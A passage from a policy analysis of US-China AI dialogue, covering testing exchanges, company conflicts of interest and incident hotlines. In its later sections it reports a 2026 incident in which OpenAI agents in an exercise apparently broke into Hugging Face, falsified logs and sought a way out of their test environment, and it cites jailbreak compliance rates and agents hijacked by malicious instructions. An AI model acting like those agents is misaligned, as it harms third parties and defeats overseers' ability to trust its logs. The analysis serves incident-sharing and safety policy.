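| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | State planning commission; industry ministry |
| Diplomacy | State Department; Treasury | Foreign Ministry; Commerce Ministry |
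| Political approval | The president and his staff | The Communist Party's top leaders |

Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads the talks for China, oversees finance and trade. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the CAC, and two other vice premiers, Ding Xuexiang and Zhang Guoqing, oversee science policy and industry respectively. If He Lifeng came home convinced that the filter was needed, he would have to persuade these colleagues. Bessent, who leads for the United States, has more direct influence over testing through the June order, but the Asia Society points out that his small staff has little background in AI.

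On 4 October 2026 Trump announced another body to coordinate American policy, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to examine the risks and recommend what the federal government should do, and will answer to Trump and his chief of staff. The force therefore combines security authority with access to the president. It has less expertise, since Clayton has no background in the tech industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). None of the force's four named leaders comes from the Treasury, which leads the talks with China, or the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

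### Does the proposed remedy follow?

The Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to emerge over at least one to two years, and does not propose one big agency. Expert bodies would compare evaluations, security and diplomatic institutions would supervise them, and the two governments would begin with narrow measures on risks they both recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological misuse.

This only partly follows from the diagnosis. Layered talks would include all the necessary people, but the gap is inside each country. A CAISI specialist who learned about the filter through an expert channel would still work for an agency that cannot require it. The Asia Society hopes that the dialogue itself will push both governments to build stronger institutions. That could happen, but a government that does not want to regulate AI companies can hold talks for years without gaining the power to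 do so.

The historical evidence is mixed. The Asia Society argues that the Geneva channel failed to survive the change of administration mainly because generalists staffed it. The incoming administration's lack of interest explains this equally well, so specialists might not have saved it. The case of China's airlines is stronger evidence, because the American and Chinese aviation regulators each had the expertise to write rules and the power to ground an airline.

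How much the fragmentation matters depends on whether all the institutions must agree or any one of them can act alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that four agencies must all approve the filter, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. The chance that all four approve it is about 41%. If instead any of four companies can adopt the filter by itself, and each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one adopts it is about 59%. The American system offers several independent chances of this kind.

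But one company's filter does little good if someone planning a poisoning can switch to a competitor's model. Preventing this kind of misuse eventually requires a rule for all developers, and the Chinese system is better equipped than the American one to set it. A method that mainly prevents a company's own agents from causing accidents is useful even if only one developer adopts it.

Another difficulty is that the new American process tests only cyber capabilities, the subject the United States will find hardest to discuss with China. The Asia Society considers cyber operations particularly sensitive because US officials accuse China of hacking American infrastructure, and it suggests that weapons risks may be easier to discuss.

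### Who should attend?

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names only senior economic officials at the September session. Most proposals would add people who know more about AI, but the proposals differ on whom to add.

In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) wanted more scientists and company experts in unofficial AI talks, because most participants then came from foreign policy or the military. They expected scientists to keep the conversation on testing methods and away from geopolitics. MacCarthy and Schonander prefer specialists from government agencies. The Asia Society wants CAISI, the Chinese association's members and the companies to contribute, and would add the Energy Department's experts if the talks turn to weapons. It would leave the NSA out at first, despite its expertise, because it is a spy agency.

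*A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, emphasizes regular meetings and a narrow agenda. Regular meetings also matter for the choice of participants, since specialists can hardly follow up on a test if they meet only once.

| Participants | What they can do with the filter | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Government testers | Check whether it works on several companies' models | Power to require it |
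| Company laboratory staff | Put it into a product | Independence from their employer |
| Academics | Study it and publish the results | Control over products and rules |
| Senior officials | Order a review or propose a rule | Time and technical knowledge |

The two delegations need not include the same kinds of people. American companies decide for themselves which filters to use, so the American side most needs a channel to their safety teams. The most useful Chinese participant might be an official from the CAC or an expert from TC260, who could start turning a good idea into a requirement.

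Access to senior officials also matters, but they don't need to attend discussions of test questions. Before a meeting, each government could decide who at home will receive the results and when that person must respond, so that its specialist returns to someone who expects a recommendation.

### The companies' conflict of interest

Companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and they have money at stake in what those people recommend. A company could therefore present its commercial preference as technical advice. For example, a developer might dismiss the filter because it annoys paying customers, while one that already had such a filter might ask the government to require one of every developer, partly to burden competitors.

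The June executive order shows how much such interests can influence policy. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access before release, while the signed version asks for about a month. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says he reportedly did so after David Sacks, a technology investor and his former AI adviser, raised concerns. A shorter review may be reasonable when models change so quickly, but testers will have about a third as long to find problems.

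Similar conflicts of interest exist in China. Shanghai AI Laboratory both develops and tests models, and company experts help write the standards that their employers must meet. The American accord has a comparable weakness, because each developer commissions its own assessors.

Excluding everyone with ties to a company would also deprive the government of people who have worked inside frontier laboratories. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. The Asia Society links this to the administration's quarrels with the company. A better safeguard would be to let company staff explain and demonstrate a method, have government testers try it on competitors' models, and leave the recommendation to officials with no stake in the result.

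### When people leave

Institutions can also lose what their staff have learned. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. Some tasks in his own order of June 2026 are similar to those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. American agencies therefore had to return to work that the Biden administration had already assigned, more than 16 months after the order was revoked.

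CAISI may soon lose more people. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could narrow the gap between expertise and authority by putting people who understand testing closer to the president. It could also leave the center with fewer people able to run the tests, and those who move could lose their jobs with the next change of government. The Super Intelligence Force may be short-lived. Its 120 days end in early February 2027, and the government could extend its work or hand it to another body, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

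Leadership at China's main AI regulator has been steadier. Zhuang Rongwen has run the CAC since 2018, before the American center existed. That gives the Chinese side a better chance of remembering what the two sides agreed at an earlier meeting, although the engineers below him may still leave.

Written records and shared test software would preserve part of what specialists learn, but not the tacit knowledge that Ding considers essential for complex technology. Each side would therefore also need several people who knew the work and their counterparts. A law giving CAISI a permanent mandate and budget would protect it better than an executive order, which the next president can revoke. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so such a law would probably need support from both parties.

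## Can the exchanges on testing and incidents agreed in 2026 supply useful feedback?

In November 2026 Bessent described two planned exchanges with China. In the first, specialists would compare how the two countries test advanced models before release, which could show whether a mitigation works outside the country that developed it. The second would let each government promptly warn the other about a serious incident, and these warnings could show how real systems fail.

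Neither exchange has published rules yet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen meeting that public statements did not cover who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The Brazilian magazine Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA ‘sob controle humano’* predicted that the details would come within days of the meeting, but none had come to light by 4 December. In Shenzhen, Trump said having at least minimal safeguards on AI was positive. When asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil o AI*.

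### What each country tests

In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Its testers made plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In a separate test, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party.

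Chinese regulators apply a different standard. A model could meet the 95% refusal rate in their content standard and still comply with 94% of CAISI's requests. This is possible because the Chinese questions are mostly about content that the authorities forbid, and because a model may refuse a blunt question but answer it inside a jailbreak. The two governments also judge political answers by opposite standards, so US evaluators may fault a reply that Chinese regulators accept.

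Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests are closer to CAISI's concerns. In July 2025 it published results for Chinese and American models on seven risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-copying. It graded the models against the yellow and red lines in its risk framework. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

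Nobody can put a yellow grade and a 94% compliance rate on one scale, because the grade depends largely on what a model can do, while the compliance rate measures how often it does what it is asked. Such results also go out of date quickly. Nine months after the Shanghai tests found no model past the yellow line for cyberattacks, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public after the model found unknown weaknesses in software.

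A Chinese delegate may also hear an American test result as an accusation. According to AsiaOne, Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said after Shenzhen that keeping the US lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An article in Tech Policy Press called Chinese open-source models riskier than American ones, citing an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

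Such a finding can be correct and still be of little use to the developer. To rerun the test and see whether a new safeguard helped, Moonshot would need to know how the testers phrased the requests, what they counted as a refusal and which settings they used. The reported pause in CAISI's publications makes an official exchange more important for sharing these details.

China has shown some signs of interest in testing. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. It also describes a post by the state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers took as a signal of China's conditions for the September talks. CCTV wanted the United States to investigate its own companies first and have outsiders audit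 them. An exchange that covered only American findings about Chinese models would fall well short of those demands.

### Why honest tests can disagree

American and allied institutes have already tried to run the same tests in several countries, through an international network of AI safety institutes that does not include China. In 2025 Singapore led an exercise in which members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Mandarin. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. People and another language model then scored the replies.

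Both the models' safeguards and the automated judge were more reliable in some languages than in others, so a gap between English and Mandarin scores can result from the judge's errors. In a later exercise, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. They focused on how to run such tests more than on the models' scores, because methods for testing agents were still new. Even countries that trust each other and share software found it hard to compare results, so American and Chinese testers should expect to spend their first meetings on testing methods.

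The next example uses invented figures to show how much the marking matters. A filter cuts the number of dangerous answers in 200 runs from 24 to 8, and three scorers mark the same answers.

| Scorer | Failures counted before | Failures counted after | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks every answer correctly | 24 | 8 | 8 | 67% |
| Misses half the failures | 12 | 4 | 4 | 67% |
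| Finds all failures but also flags 12 harmless answers each time | 36 | 20 | 8 | 44% |

The filter worked equally well in all three rows, but a laboratory using the second scorer would report half the benefit in percentage points, and one using the third would report a smaller relative fall. The two countries could detect such differences in scoring by each scoring a sample of the other's answers, starting with harmless subjects.

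The choice of subject also matters. Siddiqui and colleagues found at least moderate overlap between American and Chinese documents on every major risk they tracked except privacy. Singapore's exercise included privacy, but it would be a poor subject for the two countries to start with because their testers might disagree about what counts as a failure. Reliability would be easier because the documents overlapped more on it.

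### An invented comparison

Suppose an American laboratory and a Chinese one both try the filter that checks whole conversations. Each sends its own model 200 disguised requests for dangerous information with the filter off and 200 with it on, and counts a failure whenever the model gives useful help. The figures are invented.

| Laboratory | Failures without the filter | Failures with the filter | Fall in percentage points | 95% interval |
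|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 24 of 200 (12%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 8 | About 3 to 13 |
| Chinese | 22 of 200 (11%) | 19 of 200 (9.5%) | 1.5 | About −4 to 7 |

The 95% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The American range lies entirely above zero, so the filter probably helped. The Chinese range includes zero, so that laboratory has found no clear benefit, but it has not shown that the filter fails, because a fall of 7 points would also fit its data.

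The data also do not yet show that the filter works on the American model but not on the Chinese one. The two falls differ by 6.5 points, and the interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 14, so chance could explain it.

More runs would help. If the true failure rates were the ones in the table, about 600 runs in each of the four groups would give the laboratories an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the Chinese laboratory would need about 6,400 runs with the filter and 6,400 without it for the same chance of confirming a benefit of only 1.5 points. It might reasonably decide that such a small benefit isn't worth the effort.

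Each laboratory should report its raw counts, the exact model version, the language, the number of attempts allowed for each request and the rule for marking answers. It should also say whether the 200 requests were all different. If it used 20 requests ten times each, repeated runs of the same request would tend to succeed or fail together, and the 200 runs might provide only as much information as 70 separate ones. Both laboratories also need to count the harmless requests that the filter blocked, since a filter that blocked everything would have no failures.

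The next test should separate the possible causes of the gap. Both laboratories could put the filter on the same open-weight model, send it the same requests in English and Chinese, and grade a sample of each other's answers. Matching results would mean that the original gap, if real, probably came from differences in the models or requests they had used. If the results still differed by more than chance would explain, the laboratories should compare their procedures before changing any product.

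For now, the American laboratory has a reason to keep its filter, and the Chinese laboratory has a reason to keep testing the filter but not yet to recommend that a regulator require it. The Americans would also benefit if Chinese specialists reported disappointing results as well as successes, because a disappointing result might mean that the filter depends on some feature of the American model that the next version could lack.

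### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel, by contrast, is mainly meant to keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Governments could use it to warn of rogue AI systems detected anywhere in the world or to explain an autonomous system's actions, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats ahead of Washington summit*.

Governments can share only the incidents they know about, and Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious ones. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but the reports go to the state government. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents,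 in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious one. Those rules were written for network failures and data leaks, so they might not cover an AI agent that misbehaved without causing damage.

Before the September talks, the US government suggested a looser arrangement in which American and Chinese laboratories would "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress. The Center considers self-policing inadequate after the summer's incidents. A company that has just lost control of its agents has an incentive to delay telling anyone.

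The most detailed public design is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They provisionally recommend a voluntary channel that carries only factual, technical information, with no accusations and no exchange of intelligence. They concede that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but would start building the channel anyway because waiting for mature reporting systems could take too long.

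The two governments would also have to agree on which incidents to report. Experts have suggested quite different thresholds. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, would be reportable under some of them but not others.

| Who suggests it | When to notify the other country | Would the Hugging Face break-in count? |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo | An AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country | Yes |
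| Kyle Chan, Brookings | An incident causes serious physical or economic harm, such as the shutdown of a hospital | Probably not |
| US proposal of September 2026 | An incident could threaten national security | Unclear |
| Elmgren and Koh | An AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response | Probably not |

Triolo's threshold would produce many more notices. That could overwhelm the staff, but it would also give them practice and bring in reports of near misses, which developers can learn from before anyone is hurt. A high threshold suits a crisis line better. The governments could use both thresholds, calling urgently about dangerous incidents and sending a monthly list of the rest.

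Agreed terms matter because staff may have only minutes to read a translated notice. Elmgren and Koh suggest a standard template based on existing work such as the reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They would exclude attacks clearly traced to a government and slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. Melanie Sisson of Brookings likewise separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. But in the first hours nobody may know whether an incident was an accident or an attack, so the channel would have to accept notices before the cause was known.

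Both ends of the channel also need competent staff on duty. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff. Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing the State Department with CAISI on the American side, and the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration on the Chinese side, so that diplomats and engineers would work together. They wrote before economic officials took over the dialogue. If the Treasury and He Lifeng's trade team now run the channel, they will have to bring in engineers from other agencies.

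Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He warns that automated cyberattacks and counterattacks could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because they think political crises interrupt military contacts more easily. The proposals suit different emergencies, since a civilian regulator could hardly explain a weapon's behaviour and a military officer would know little about a company's training run. Whichever channel is used, Sisson thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

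A channel also needs rules for sensitive details, such as which explanations must wait until the developer has repaired the fault. Finally, the two sides need to review incidents after reporting them. Otherwise, they would learn that accidents had happened but little about how to prevent more. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue in which the two sides would share information routinely, notify each other of incidents and review them afterwards.

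### One notification from start to finish

The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the uses and limits of an incident notice. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform from 11 to 13 July 2026 and falsified logs during the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August 2026 technical report.

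China had a stake in the platform. Roughly 70% of the derivative models there, which are adaptations of someone else's model, build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. If the incident channel had existed and a notice had gone through it, the sequence might have looked like this:

1. OpenAI tells the US government what its agents have done.
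2. American specialists check whether the activity has stopped and which systems it may have reached.
3. The duty officer in Washington tells Beijing when the break-in happened, whether it is over and which files may be unsafe. He adds that it appears to have been an accident, and how sure the specialists are.
4. Chinese officials warn companies that keep models on the platform, and report back anything unusual the companies find.
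5. After OpenAI has repaired the fault, specialists from both countries discuss why it happened.
6. Chinese laboratories check whether their own exercises have the same weakness, and later tell the Americans what they found and changed.

The first four steps limit the damage and might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an American attack. But a faster link to Beijing would not have helped much, because OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to discover whose agents had carried it out. Before 20 July, the US government could have reported only that somebody had attacked Hugging Face, which the public had known since 16 July. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have helped more. Early accounts may also be wrong, as the falsified logs show, so the notice in step 3 should state how sure the specialists are.

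The feedback comes from steps 5 and 6. METR reviewed the agents' behaviour in August and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exercise would be scored. A Chinese laboratory that runs similar exercises could therefore check how its own agents behave when they don't know the scoring rules, and whether its supposedly closed test environment has a way out. If the laboratory then changed the environment and repeated the exercise, it could report how many agents still tried to leave, and the Americans could compare that number with their own.

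Warning the other country about an incident takes different people and less time than learning from it. Duty officers can send a useful warning within hours without knowing the cause. Testers may need weeks to find the cause and months to show that a repair works. The channel could therefore work well as a crisis line, with every call answered and nobody retaliating, while the same kind of accident kept happening. If specialists met afterwards and compared what had gone wrong, they could improve safety even if the channel had failed during the crisis.

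### Calls that nobody answered

The record of US-China hotlines is poor. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the embassy bombing of 1999 and the aircraft collision of 2001. The two countries later added a telephone link between their defence ministries, but China did not use it during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

Kimmel recounts that in February 2023, after an American fighter had shot down the Chinese balloon, the Chinese military did not connect Lloyd Austin's call, even though China was best able to explain the balloon. This failure is the most worrying one for AI because a government whose AI system had caused an accident abroad might be just as unwilling to talk.

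Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, similarly thinks China might withhold information after a major AI security incident, as it did with COVID-19. American companies were open about their incidents in 2026, but the US government might not be. In all four failures, the Americans wanted to talk and the Chinese did not, so these cases do not show whether Washington would answer an embarrassing call from Beijing.

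The record may look worse than it is, because answered calls seldom make the news. Some failures also had technical causes that the AI channel could avoid. The defence link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is too slow for a fast-moving cyberattack. But better equipment can't remove the political cause. A civilian line wouldn't fully solve the problem either, since the hotline that failed in 1999 and 2001 was not military.

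Regular use might help more. Elmgren and Koh want routine, non-emergency exchanges so that staff on both sides stay in practice. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also argues for regular exchanges. One precedent is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1988 and sent each other routine notices about missile launches and arms control. An officer who receives a routine message every week knows that the line works, and can answer an unusual one without first asking whether a reply is a political concession.

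Godek and Elmgren use the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as their model. Under it, American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude that such contacts can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some benefit. But China cancelled the meetings after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and they resumed only in April 2024. A similar gap in AI contacts would span several generations of models, though the specialists might remember enough to start again.

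### Starting with past incidents

The two governments can learn from past accidents without a working hotline. The Center for American Progress proposed that the American side open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and let Chinese officials ask questions. It quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, who considers honest accounts of such events a powerful way to influence China. No published account of the talks mentions such a briefing.

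The briefing would require the United States to disclose little new information, because OpenAI and METR had already published reports on the incident. Chinese officials could use it to ask questions, such as which fixes the company tried first and why they failed. They have a reason to listen. The think tank suspects that the Communist Party fears a hastily released American model more than anything from its own laboratories, which it thinks it controls.

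Other experts consulted by VOA had similarly modest hopes for the November round. They thought an initial exchange about recent incidents, safety practices and risks would show that both governments were serious. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown called a conversation about risk, and about what each country can do within its own system, "the low-hanging fruit".

Such an exchange would provide feedback only if both sides contributed and kept meeting. At a first meeting, each side could describe one accident or near miss of its own, including which safeguard failed. At the next, each could report what its laboratories had changed since then and share incident counts from before and after the change.
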